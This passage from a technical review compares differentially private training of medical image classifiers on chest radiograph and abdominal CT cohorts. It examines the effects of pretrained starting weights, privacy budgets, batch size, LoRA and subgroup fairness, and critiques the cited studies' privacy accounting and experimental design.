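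The study also included 1,625 abdominal CT scans from a Munich hospital, 867 of them from patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer. No pretrained weights were available for these three-dimensional scans, so the network was trained from scratch on 975 of them.

| AUROC | ε = 0.29 | ε = 0.54 | ε = 1.06 | ε = 2.04 | ε = 4.71 | ε ≈ 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
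| Chest radiographs, pretrained | 83.1 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Abdominal CT, from scratch | 86.8 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

The radiograph network's AUROC fell by 2.4 points at ε = 7.89 and by 6.6 points at ε = 0.29. Clinical networks rarely keep an AUROC above 83 under such a strict guarantee. The stricter setting matters because the guarantee covers single images, and patients in this cohort have about four on average. For a patient with four images, converting to a group guarantee raises ε from 0.29 to about 1.2, with δ still below 0.0001. At ε = 7.89, the same conversion leaves that patient with no guarantee.

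Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained the radiograph network from scratch. Without differential privacy, it did about as well as the pretrained network. With privacy, the pretrained network was more accurate and needed a smaller privacy budget to reach a given accuracy. This comparison is valuable because it changes the starting weights within a single cohort. Pretraining also helped far more with privacy than without it in the language and photograph benchmarks.

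The CT result is a weak counterexample because the task was easy. A network trained from scratch on fewer than 1,000 scans lost only 0.4 points at ε = 8, but the non-private network separated cancer patients from controls almost perfectly, so the private one had a strong signal to learn from.

The privacy budgets reported for the CT scans may also be too low. The paper gives a sampling rate of 0.31, which is 512 divided by all 1,625 scans. If the batches of 512 came from the 975 training scans, the true rate was about 0.53 and the true ε was higher than stated. The δ of 0.001 is also loose, because it is about one divided by the number of training scans.

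### Networks tested at other hospitals

Hospitals often use networks developed elsewhere. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, tested private training under these conditions with 591,682 radiographs from five collections in four countries. They again started a ResNet9 from MIMIC-CXR weights. They fine-tuned it on each collection in turn, without privacy and with ε between 0.72 and 1.17, and tested it on the other four. The table gives AUROC for five labels, averaged over the four networks trained elsewhere.

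| Test collection | Trained on the same collection, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 94 | 87 | 87 |
| ChestX-ray14, United States | 78 | 73 | 71 |
| CheXpert, United States | 82 | 75 | 74 |
| UKA-CXR, Germany | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| PadChest, Spain | 89 | 82 | 82 |

Performance fell by 5 to 18 points when models were applied to radiographs from another hospital, and differentially private training lowered it by at most 2 more. The drop was largest for UKA-CXR, an intensive care collection in which every image is an anteroposterior view, meaning the X-ray beam enters from the front.

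The paper's title slightly overstates the result in claiming that privacy comes at "no performance costs". None of the averages differed significantly, but that does not prove they are equal. The private network scored lower in 11 of the 20 pairs of training and test collections, higher in 6 and the same in 3, and the average difference was about half a point. For cardiomegaly alone, the private networks scored significantly lower than the ordinary ones, 81 against 83.

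Private training lowers accuracy on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, as the Aachen cohort showed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that the loss disappears at other hospitals because DP-SGD reduces overfitting. A network trained without differential privacy can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as its patient mix or equipment, that do not help at another.

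Pretraining is another possible explanation. Every network began with weights learned from 210,652 radiographs at a hospital outside the study, and much of its accuracy at a new site may come from those weights. Testing the MIMIC-CXR network on all five collections before any fine-tuning would help show whether it does. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to a hospital that starts from random weights or weights pretrained on photographs.

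### How the loss depends on cohort size

The noise in DP-SGD scales roughly with 1/(N·ε), so cutting ε to a quarter increases it about as much as cutting the cohort to a quarter. The results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues can therefore serve as a rough test of cohort size.

On the chest radiographs, lowering ε from 1.06 to 0.29 reduced AUROC by 1.9 points. The noise rose about as much as it would have if the cohort had shrunk from 153,502 images to 42,000 at ε = 1.06. On the CT scans, the same change in ε reduced AUROC by 8.7 points, and the rise in noise was equivalent to shrinking the cohort from 975 scans to about 270. Actually shrinking the cohorts would reduce AUROC by more than this, because networks learn less from fewer images even without differential privacy.

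The extra noise hurt performance far less on the large cohort, but only that cohort's model started from pretrained weights. The next table compares the classification studies.

| Cohort | Training images | Starting weights | Loss at a strict budget | Loss at a looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 975 | random | 4.1 (ε = 1.06) | 0.4 (ε = 8) |
| Children's radiographs | 4,389 | not stated | 11.2 (ε = 0.52) | 7.8 (ε = 2.69) |
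| UKA-CXR | 153,502 | MIMIC-CXR | 4.7 (ε = 1.06) | 2.4 (ε = 7.89) |
| CheXpert | 223,000 | ImageNet-21K | 3.6 (ε = 1) | 0.7 (ε = 8) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 259,000 | ImageNet-21K | 4.7 (ε = 1) | 1.6 (ε = 8) |

Across studies, accuracy loss does not fall steadily as the cohort grows. The smallest cohort had a smaller loss than the largest at both privacy budgets because its task was much easier. The losses in the two small cohorts, which both involve a yes-or-no diagnosis, differ far more than those in the three large cohorts.

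The table can't show how much of the loss any single factor explains, because the studies differ in several ways at once. The networks range from 4.9 million to 72 million weights, and the batches from about 128 images to 4,096. Training started from pretrained weights for all the large cohorts but not for the CT cohort. The table also doesn't establish that ImageNet-21K is a better starting point than MIMIC-CXR, since the ImageNet-21K runs also had more training images, a larger network and much larger batches.

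CheXpert marks some findings as uncertain. Berrada and colleagues counted an uncertain pleural effusion as present, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, in the transfer study, counted it as absent, so the same radiograph could have opposite effusion labels in the two studies.

The 2026 comparison cites a review of 74 studies with broadly similar results. The review found that medical models remain clinically useful at moderate privacy budgets near ε = 10, but that accuracy commonly drops near ε = 1, especially in small and heterogeneous cohorts. Models trained on the large radiograph cohorts did better, losing only about 4 to 5 points at ε ≈ 1, and all of them started from pretrained weights. Whether a model that loses 5 points is still useful depends on the clinical task, so no single ε marks the limit.

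Small cohorts are common in practice, especially for new diseases. *Privacy in Practice* (2022) studies the detection of COVID-19 in radiographs, using 3,616 images of the disease. It criticizes earlier private COVID-19 models for small datasets and weak or unclear privacy guarantees, corrects for the imbalance between patients with and without the disease, and tests stricter privacy budgets. Unclear guarantees are a wider problem, because a reported accuracy means little without ε, δ, the accountant and the unit of protection. To provide evidence on pretraining, a study also has to state its starting weights, which Ziller and colleagues did not do.

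### How strict the budget needs to be

A hospital that can accept a looser privacy budget loses less accuracy, so pretraining matters less to it. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), a study by Ziller's group that later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, argues for such budgets. Using standard networks that a hospital could train without a large computing cluster, it finds that even very loose guarantees protect much better than ordinary training, with comparable accuracy. The guarantee again covers single images, and the researchers did not know which images belonged to the same patient.

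These attacks try to reconstruct training images. Berrada and colleagues demonstrated one on CheXpert, giving the attacker the gradient from a single radiograph in the first training step. The attacker recovered an almost identical image from the ordinary gradient. When the gradient was clipped and noise was added, the recovered image looked like random noise.

An attacker would not normally see these gradients if a hospital shared only the finished network. Federated learning exposes more, because several hospitals train on their own patients' images and send their updated models to a central server, which combines them. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* points out that keeping the images in the hospital does not guarantee privacy, because attackers can reconstruct input data from gradients.

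Membership inference, which means finding out whether a person's record was in the training data, is a different threat. *Privacy in Practice* tested it by attacking its COVID-19 classifiers, and its results indicate that the level of privacy a hospital needs may vary from task to task. Berrada and colleagues give a formal result for a related attack. At ε = 8, an attacker who has narrowed a record down to 18 or more equally likely candidates cannot pick the right one more than half the time.

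These findings support budgets near ε = 8 when the attacker knows little about the patients. They support very loose budgets less strongly, because the protection there depends on the failure of the attacks researchers have tried so far, and a hospital cannot take back a released network if someone later finds a better attack.

### Accuracy by age and sex

Clipping and noise limit what a network can learn from a small number of records, so private training could reduce accuracy most for small groups of patients. Earlier experiments on faces and other photographs found wider accuracy gaps between groups under private training. Results for the Aachen cohort are more mixed. The table shows AUROC by group from the 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues.

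| Group | Share of training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3% | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
| 30–59 | 28% | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60–69 | 24% | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70–79 | 32% | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 14% | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |
| Women | 34% | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 6.2 |
| Men | 66% | 89.5 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 6.8 |

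Patients under 30 are by far the smallest age group, yet the network was most accurate for them and lost the least accuracy. It also did slightly better on women, the smaller group by sex, than on men. Group size therefore doesn't explain the loss here. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think young patients cooperate better during the exam and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their images easier to read.

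They conclude that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. The results support this well for sex, but less well for age at strict privacy budgets. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29.

For diagnoses too, difficulty seems to matter more than the number of images. At ε = 7.89 the network lost 3.8 points on congestion and 1.6 on right-sided pleural effusion. The loss was almost uncorrelated with the number of images showing the finding (r = 0.06), but it tended to be larger for findings that were already hard to classify without privacy. These correlations are rough because there were only eight findings.

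In the CT cohort, the private network was less accurate for women than for men. The gap was 1.0 points without privacy and 3.2 points at ε = 1.06, but the test set had only 325 scans. The study measured fairness as the difference in accuracy between a group and the other patients, and found no consistent trend in this measure as the privacy budget changed.

The transfer study found no significant difference between private and ordinary networks for either sex at any of the five test sites. The only significant difference by age was among patients aged 70 and over in VinDr-CXR, where the private networks did 4 points worse. That group had 149 test images, including three with collapsed lung tissue and four with pleural effusion, so chance could easily explain the result.

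Berrada and colleagues examined more kinds of groups in MIMIC-CXR, dividing patients by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these. Over 20 training runs, they measured how far each group's AUROC fell below that of the whole population. At ε = 8, private training changed this shortfall by close to zero on average in both large and small groups, although individual results varied more in small groups. The largest shortfall shrank as ε rose from 0.5 to 8, which fits the wider age gap at strict budgets in Aachen.

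They also tested whether such gaps come from privacy itself or from lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they trained a private network from scratch to about 81% accuracy at ε = 8. An ordinary network that reached 93% had a much smaller gap between classes. But when they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80%, accuracy on the worst class was similar to the private network's.

If that holds for radiographs, pretraining should narrow the gaps between patients by restoring accuracy. The Aachen study is consistent with this, since the gain from pretraining under differentially private training appeared to go mainly to the under-represented groups.

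## A controlled comparison of starting weights for chest radiographs

The hospital studies differ in network, cohort and batch size as well as in starting weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2026) kept the network and training procedure nearly constant and varied the starting weights. In-domain weights, pretrained on another hospital's radiographs, gave the highest average AUROC at every privacy budget. They outperformed ImageNet weights by 2.6 points without privacy and by 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1.

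The ranking looks solid for the conditions tested, but the size of the lead is harder to interpret, because the in-domain network had already learned the five target labels before fine-tuning and ImageNet weights have done much better in studies with larger batches.

### One network, five starting points

The main network is ConvNeXt-Small, the convolutional image network with 49.5 million weights that earlier sections used as an example. Each run fine-tuned it from one of five starting points:

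- random weights, drawn from a normal distribution scaled to the size of each layer
- ImageNet weights, from training with labels on about 1.3 million photographs
- DINOv3 weights, from Meta AI's training without labels on about 1.7 billion web images
- in-domain weights, from training with labels on 153,255 frontal radiographs in MIMIC-CXR
- weights from the same MIMIC-CXR pretraining under DP-SGD, which also protects the MIMIC-CXR patients

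Training without labels, as in the first phase of Tang and colleagues' method, is called self-supervised learning. For DINOv3, a vision transformer first learned from the web images, and the ConvNeXt then learned to imitate its features.

The sensitive data were 591,884 radiographs from five collections in four countries, not including MIMIC-CXR. Every network learned to predict the same five labels: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia and "no finding". With five starting points, five collections and five privacy settings, the main experiment had 125 runs and took 1,616 GPU hours.

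For the private runs, the researchers chose the noise multiplier σ so that 150 epochs would reach a target ε of 2, 5, 8 or 11, then stopped each run once it reached an ε of 1, 3, 6 or 9. On CheXpert this gave σ = 1.123 and about 40 epochs at the strictest budget (ε ≤ 1), and σ = 0.571 and about 100 epochs at the loosest (ε ≤ 9). Batches held 128 images on average, and the clipping limit C was 4. The noise in one update of the whole network is therefore at least 62 times as long as the signal at the strictest budget and 31 times as long at the loosest.

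The researchers kept the model from the epoch with the highest AUROC on separate validation images in each run. An earlier version of the preprint used VinDr-CXR's test images for this choice, which slightly inflates test results. It also counted findings with uncertain CheXpert labels as absent. The final version sets aside 3,000 of VinDr-CXR's training images for validation and ignores uncertain labels for atelectasis and pleural effusion. The starting weights rank in the same order under private training in both versions.

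### AUROC at each privacy budget

The table shows AUROC averaged over the five labels and then over the five collections.

| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| In-domain | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

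Without differential privacy, the three pretrained networks score within 2.6 points of each other. At ε ≤ 1, the in-domain network loses 5.1 points, the DINOv3 network 12.5 and the ImageNet network 17.8. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had expected this pattern, reasoning that noise lowers a network's performance in proportion to how much it still has to learn.

Loosening the privacy budget helps surprisingly little. The ImageNet network gains 5.8 points between ε ≤ 1 and ε ≤ 9, and another 12 when trained without privacy. Most studies in this field report much smaller losses at ε near 8, which is a first sign that something besides the privacy budget limited these networks.

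The in-domain weights ranked first in 24 of the 25 combinations of collection and privacy setting. The exception was UKA-CXR without privacy, where they tied with DINOv3 at 88.8. The next table gives the results for each collection at ε ≤ 1.

| Collection | Training images | ImageNet | DINOv3 | In-domain | In-domain, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 12,000 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
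| ChestX-ray14, United States | 77,870 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| PadChest, Spain | 79,697 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 84.6 | 89.6 |
| CheXpert, United States | 115,458 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 83.5 |
| UKA-CXR, Germany | 137,902 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 88.8 |

In-domain weights outperform ImageNet weights by 31.1 points on VinDr-CXR, the smallest collection, and by 9.7 to 14.5 points on the other four, with no clear trend by size among those four. Small cohorts may well gain more from in-domain weights, but the evidence for this comes from only one collection.

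Other measures mostly gave similar results. At ε ≤ 1 the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUROC when a finding is rare, averaged 49.1 for the in-domain network, 35.6 for DINOv3, 27.8 for ImageNet and 18.7 for random weights. However, the in-domain network was less well calibrated than ImageNet or random weights. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 8.4 points, compared with 7.5 for ImageNet and 5.8 for random weights. A clinic that wanted to read its outputs as probabilities would probably have to recalibrate them.

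The researchers trained each network once. Their confidence intervals, mostly within about a point of the average, reflect variation from the choice of test images but not from the random seed. Gaps of 1 or 2 points could therefore be accidents of a single run, though gaps of 10 points are very unlikely to be.

#### The baseline with random weights

At ε ≤ 1 the in-domain network beats the one trained from scratch by 30.0 points, but this gap is weak evidence about private training. Even without clipping or noise, the network trained from scratch reached only 51.5 on VinDr-CXR and 52.9 on ChestX-ray14, which is close to chance, so privacy can't explain its failure to learn the task on those datasets.

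The training recipe is a more likely cause. The researchers fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001 and gave ordinary training 20 epochs. Those settings suit pretrained weights but give a network starting from scratch very little training. On CheXpert, Mokhtari and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet from scratch to 87.3 without privacy and 76.9 at ε = 1, while the ConvNeXt trained from scratch reached 64.9 and 52.9. The two studies' labels and test images may differ, but hardly enough to account for the 24-point gap at ε = 1.

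The comparisons between pretrained networks are sounder, because all of those networks learned the task well without privacy.

### What the domain and objective contrasts measure

The study's title claims that the pretraining domain outweighs the training objective. "Domain" here means photographs or radiographs, and "objective" means training with or without labels. To compare them, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues use ImageNet weights as a common reference:

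- domain contrast = AUROC from in-domain weights − AUROC from ImageNet weights
- objective contrast = AUROC from DINOv3 weights − AUROC from ImageNet weights

ImageNet pretraining uses labelled photographs, in-domain pretraining uses labelled chest radiographs, and DINOv3 pretraining uses unlabelled photographs.

| Average over five collections | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
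| Domain contrast | 15.3 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Objective contrast | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Both contrasts were positive in all 25 combinations of collection and privacy setting, and the domain contrast was larger in 24 of them. Both shrank as the privacy budget loosened.

Both contrasts subtract the same ImageNet figure, so the difference between them equals the AUROC from in-domain weights minus the AUROC from DINOv3 weights, which is 8.8 points at ε ≤ 1. The title therefore amounts to the claim that one in-domain network beat one DINOv3 network. That result is useful, but the ratios make it look more general than it is, because a different reference network would give different ratios for the same two networks.

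The two networks used to compare training objectives also differ in other ways. DINOv3 was trained on roughly 1,300 times as many images as the ImageNet network, and its ConvNeXt was trained to imitate a transformer. The extra data probably helped DINOv3, so the effect of dropping labels may be smaller than 6.4 points. That would strengthen the case that domain matters more than the objective, since even 1.7 billion web images did not make up for the absence of radiographs.

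The comparison lacks a fourth kind of network, one pretrained on radiographs without labels. The researchers found no public ConvNeXt of this kind, although such weights exist for other architectures. The results therefore can't show whether self-supervised learning would help more on radiographs than it did on photographs. Such a network would also separate the benefit of pretraining on radiographs from the benefit of having already learned the target labels.

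#### Comparisons without privacy

In-domain pretraining had less of an advantage in earlier work without privacy. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining…* (Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues, 2024) tested starting weights on more than 800,000 chest radiographs from six collections, with 20 findings. Self-supervised pretraining on non-medical images beat labeled ImageNet pretraining and, in certain cases, labeled pretraining on chest radiographs. The 2026 results without privacy are compatible with that, since the in-domain lead over DINOv3 was only 1.4 points on average and vanished on UKA-CXR. The in-domain advantage was large only when training was private.

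Image size may also affect the ranking. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares ImageNet, DINOv2 and DINOv3 weights on radiographs without privacy, using a vision transformer and a larger ConvNeXt with about 89 million weights. Meta AI adapted DINOv3 to high-resolution images, and according to the paper's title, resolution governs how well it transfers. The private comparison shrank every radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels, so it may understate how well DINOv3 weights can perform. Larger images would also make private training slower, and nobody has tested whether the gain would remain with the noise that private training adds.

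### Radiographs or the same five labels?

The MIMIC-CXR network differs from the ImageNet network in more than its images, because it was pretrained on the same five labels that it later had to predict. For CheXpert, the same rule-based program had also produced both sets of labels from radiology reports. After a separate search for the best setting, the MIMIC-CXR network trained privately at a learning rate of 0.000005, half that of the ImageNet and DINOv3 networks. Comparing in-domain with out-of-domain pretraining therefore mixes the effect of pretraining on radiographs with the effect of pretraining on the same labels.

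The second effect seems large, because on some collections the best in-domain network had barely started private fine-tuning.

| In-domain run | Steps to the best epoch | Epochs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 1 | 184 | 2 | 90.5 |
| VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 3 | 92 | 1 | 91.0 |
| PadChest, ε ≤ 1 | 622 | 1 | 84.6 |
| CheXpert, all four budgets | 12,628 | 14 | 78.0–78.4 |
| ChestX-ray14, ε ≤ 1 | 25,536 | 42 | 73.7 |
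| UKA-CXR, ε ≤ 1 | 36,618 | 34 | 83.5 |

AdamW, the optimizer in this study, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in each step, so 92 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 can shift a weight by about 0.0005. The weights of a new head typically start at a size of around 0.02, so after 92 steps a new head would still be close to random and could hardly score 91.0. An earlier version of the preprint states that every network received a new head, but with so few steps it seems more likely that the in-domain network kept its trained one.

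If the 92 steps of private training barely changed the network that came out of MIMIC-CXR pretraining, the score of 91.0 on VinDr-CXR afterwards mostly measures how well a network trained in one hospital works in another. A hospital could then get most of that performance by downloading the pretrained network and using it unchanged, with no privacy loss for its own patients (ε = 0).

The objection that Tramèr and colleagues made to the CIFAR-10 benchmark, that pretraining has already taught the network the target classes, applies here too.

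The objection doesn't apply equally to all five collections. On ChestX-ray14 and UKA-CXR, the in-domain network kept improving until it had used almost the whole privacy budget. When the researchers trained it on only the other four collections, it scored 66.2 on UKA-CXR at ε ≤ 1, against 83.5 after fine-tuning on UKA-CXR's own images. The corresponding scores on VinDr-CXR were 88.6 and 90.5. Private fine-tuning therefore added 17.3 points on the German hospital's images but only 1.9 on the Vietnamese images.

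The 125 runs do not include a test of the MIMIC-CXR network before fine-tuning, which would take little compute and help measure the overlap. A network pretrained on radiographs for other findings would better isolate the effect of the domain. It would also better match the situation of a hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from public collections.

### Privacy spent before the best epoch

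Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so a network that peaks early has used less of it by then. At ε ≤ 1, the in-domain network peaked after 18.6 epochs on average, compared with 37.0 for DINOv3, 38.4 for random weights and 39.4 for ImageNet. It had used 67% of the budget by that point, while the other three had used 96% to 99%.

The saving in ε varies a lot between datasets. The in-domain network reached its best epoch at ε = 0.2 on VinDr-CXR, 0.4 on PadChest and 0.7 on CheXpert, but at 1.0 on both ChestX-ray14 and UKA-CXR. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues present early convergence as a separate benefit, and they argued in the earlier version that papers should report the ε a run achieved instead of its target.

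The smaller figures are not valid guarantees for this experiment, because the researchers trained each network until it reached the cap before picking the best epoch. The decision to keep epoch 2 depended on epochs 3 to 41 being worse, and those later epochs also used the patients' images. The choice of epoch can therefore reveal something about the patients that the first two epochs alone would not. If the hospital states the ε of the whole run, the DP-SGD proof covers the choice, because it holds even if every intermediate network is released.

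To claim the lower figure, a hospital would have to fix the number of steps before looking at its data, for example by copying the step count from another hospital's experiment. The stated budget also does not protect the patients in the validation images, which the researchers used to compare epochs without adding noise.

Early convergence agrees with Xu and Chen's theory that good starting weights help because they shorten the noisy part of training.

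### Training fewer weights

The study also compares full fine-tuning with head-only training and LoRA, on VinDr-CXR and CheXpert, at ε ≤ 1 and ε ≤ 6, and from random, ImageNet and in-domain weights. That gives 12 configurations. LoRA replaces a frozen linear layer W₀ with

y = W₀x + (α/r) · B(Ax),

where A and B are small trainable matrices, r = 16 is the number of features between them and α = 32 is a scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the network first behaves exactly like the pretrained one. The researchers added such matrices to 72 layers.

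LoRA beat full fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 configurations, with an average gain of 4.3 points over all 12 and a maximum of 16.3. Head-only training beat full fine-tuning in 10, with an average gain of 2.1 points. For the in-domain network at ε ≤ 1, LoRA scored 92.5 on VinDr-CXR and 81.0 on CheXpert, which is 1.8 and 2.5 points below the same network's scores without privacy. With full fine-tuning, the gaps were 3.8 and 5.5 points.

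The radiograph study used batches of 128 and, like Thaker and colleagues with batches of 32, found that freezing most of the network worked better than full fine-tuning. Mokhtari and colleagues found the opposite with batches of 1,024. The radiograph result adds to the evidence that freezing most of the network helps when batches are small.

LoRA also reduces the advantage of in-domain weights over ImageNet weights. The table shows this advantage, calculated from the scores for each configuration in the earlier version of the preprint. Under full fine-tuning, the table's values are within 3.4 points of those in the final version, so the table is a fair guide, but the final version reports a smaller average gain from LoRA (4.3 points instead of 6.7).

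| In-domain lead over ImageNet weights | Full fine-tuning | Head only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 1 | 27.7 | 19.9 | 16.1 |
| VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 6 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| CheXpert, ε ≤ 1 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| CheXpert, ε ≤ 6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 3.4 |

On CheXpert, the lead of in-domain weights over ImageNet weights is a third to a half as large with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. At ε ≤ 6, ImageNet weights with LoRA (77.0) come within half a point of in-domain weights with full fine-tuning (77.5). The headline gap of 15.3 points comes from full fine-tuning, the method least suited to this batch size. A hospital that starts from ImageNet weights and uses LoRA would lose less performance than that gap suggests.

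In-domain weights still performed best in every row, including those for head-only training, where noise is a minor problem. Their features separate these findings better than features learned from photographs.

### Hospitals left out of training

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained on four of the collections together and tested on the fifth. The table shows AUROC at ε ≤ 1 on the collection left out and, for comparison, the in-domain network's AUROC after training on that collection.

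| Collection left out | ImageNet | In-domain | In-domain, trained on this collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 61.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CheXpert | 62.6 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 58.4 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| PadChest | 65.2 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| UKA-CXR | 67.4 | 66.2 | 83.5 |

Without differential privacy, the average scores on unseen hospitals were close, at 80.3 for in-domain weights and 78.5 for ImageNet weights. At ε ≤ 1 they fell to 76.5 and 62.9, drops of about 4 and 16 points.

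The 2023 transfer study found that private training caused almost no loss of accuracy at other hospitals, but all its networks started from MIMIC-CXR weights. The new results suggest that this finding depended on those weights and would not hold for a hospital starting from weights pretrained on photographs, at least with similar training methods.

UKA-CXR is the exception to the ranking. Without it, ImageNet weights scored 67.4, in-domain weights 66.2 and DINOv3 weights about 61.6. UKA-CXR images come mainly from intensive care, where patients usually lie in bed during the exam, while MIMIC-CXR covers emergency and inpatient care. The labels also differ. Radiologists in Aachen graded the severity of each finding, and the researchers counted grades 3 and 4 as present. By this rule, 47% of the UKA-CXR test images show cardiomegaly, compared with 13% in CheXpert.

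In the earlier version, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues concluded that in-domain weights may help only when the pretraining hospital resembles the one that will use the network, and that sharing chest radiographs isn't enough. That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. The gap of 1.2 points is small for a single training run, and in-domain weights were ahead again without privacy, by 72.6 to 71.3. The evidence is stronger that every set of starting weights did badly here. Fine-tuning the in-domain network on UKA-CXR's own images added 17 points at the same privacy budget, so an intensive care unit has good reason to train on its own patients.

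### The patients with the lowest AUROC

Private training can hurt some groups of patients more than others, so the researchers also measured AUROC separately for men, women and three age bands. At ε ≤ 1, the lowest-scoring group averaged 78.2 with in-domain weights and at most 69.7 with any other starting weights. In-domain weights gave this group its highest score in all five collections.

Scores differed more by age than by sex. The gap between the best and worst age bands was 3.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the starting weights, and the gap between men and women was 0.5 to 1.9 points. Patients aged 70 and over had the lowest score in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting weights.

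In the earlier version, private training widened the age gap from 4.3 to 6.3 points for DINOv3 weights and from 5.7 to 6.6 for ImageNet weights, but left it at about 4 points for in-domain weights. The network trained from scratch had a gap of only 4.5 points because it did badly for everyone, with an average of 55.4 for its worst group. It would rank among the fairest by gap alone, so the researchers recommend also reporting the worst group's score.

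The figures for VinDr-CXR deserve little weight. Only 468 of its 3,000 test images have a usable age, and 69 of those show patients aged 70 or over. About three of these 69 show atelectasis, so one unusual image could move the group's AUROC by several points.

### Why ImageNet weights did better in other studies

On CheXpert, models starting from ImageNet weights scored 67.2 at ε ≤ 1 in this comparison and 86.3 at ε = 1 in Berrada and colleagues' work. The gap matters because the value of in-domain pretraining depends on which figure is typical. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues respond only in general terms, noting that very large batches, long training and very large public datasets recover much of the accuracy lost to privacy and that most hospitals can't afford them.

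Without privacy, the two networks scored 81.8 and 90.0 on different sets of test images. That difference accounts for about 8 points of the 19-point gap, leaving about 11 attributable to private training.

A stricter privacy budget does not explain the difference, because both results are for ε of about 1, and even at ε ≤ 9 the ConvNeXt reached only 69.3. Network size probably doesn't explain it either. Berrada and colleagues used a larger network, but when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues started a ConvNeXt with only 27.8 million weights from ImageNet weights, it scored 66.5 on CheXpert, almost the same as their larger ConvNeXt. Across all the configurations they compared, the two sizes differed by 1.7 points on average.

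The pretraining set may explain part of it. Berrada and colleagues used ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of the standard ImageNet. Better pretraining clearly helped in Mehta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. For radiographs, nobody has compared the two versions of ImageNet under differentially private training with everything else held constant.

Batch size and the computing power it requires are the strongest candidates for explaining why the loss from privacy differs between studies. Three studies fine-tuned a whole network from ImageNet weights on CheXpert at ε of about 1. The loss was 14.6 points with batches of 128 in this study, 9.1 with batches of 1,024 in the study by Mokhtari and colleagues, and 3.7 with batches of 4,096 in that of Berrada and colleagues. The networks and test images also differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of batch size.

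In the experiment on unseen hospitals, when VinDr-CXR was the collection left out, the ImageNet network trained on about 411,000 radiographs, 34 times as many as VinDr-CXR provides. With privacy, its AUROC on VinDr-CXR was 61.0, hardly above the 59.4 it reached by training on VinDr-CXR's own 12,000 images, although so many more records should greatly reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. The change of hospital can't be the reason, because without privacy the pooled network scored 89.1 and the local one 88.5. The limit therefore probably lies in the training procedure, which used batches of 128.

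A plausible mechanism is that AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When noise makes up nearly all of the gradient, the updates keep their normal size but point in mostly random directions, and the network learns very slowly at a learning rate of 0.00001. Larger batches would reduce the noise in each update, making a higher learning rate safe.

Larger batches require more computation. Even with batches of 128, one private run on CheXpert from ImageNet weights took about 12 hours on a single GPU at ε ≤ 1, and a full run at ε ≤ 9 took about 31 hours. A hospital with one GPU works under conditions closer to those of the 2026 comparison, so in-domain weights probably give it a large advantage. That advantage should shrink with more computing power, but no experiment has yet compared in-domain and ImageNet weights on radiographs with batches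 in the thousands.

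## General speech pretraining for a small clinical dataset

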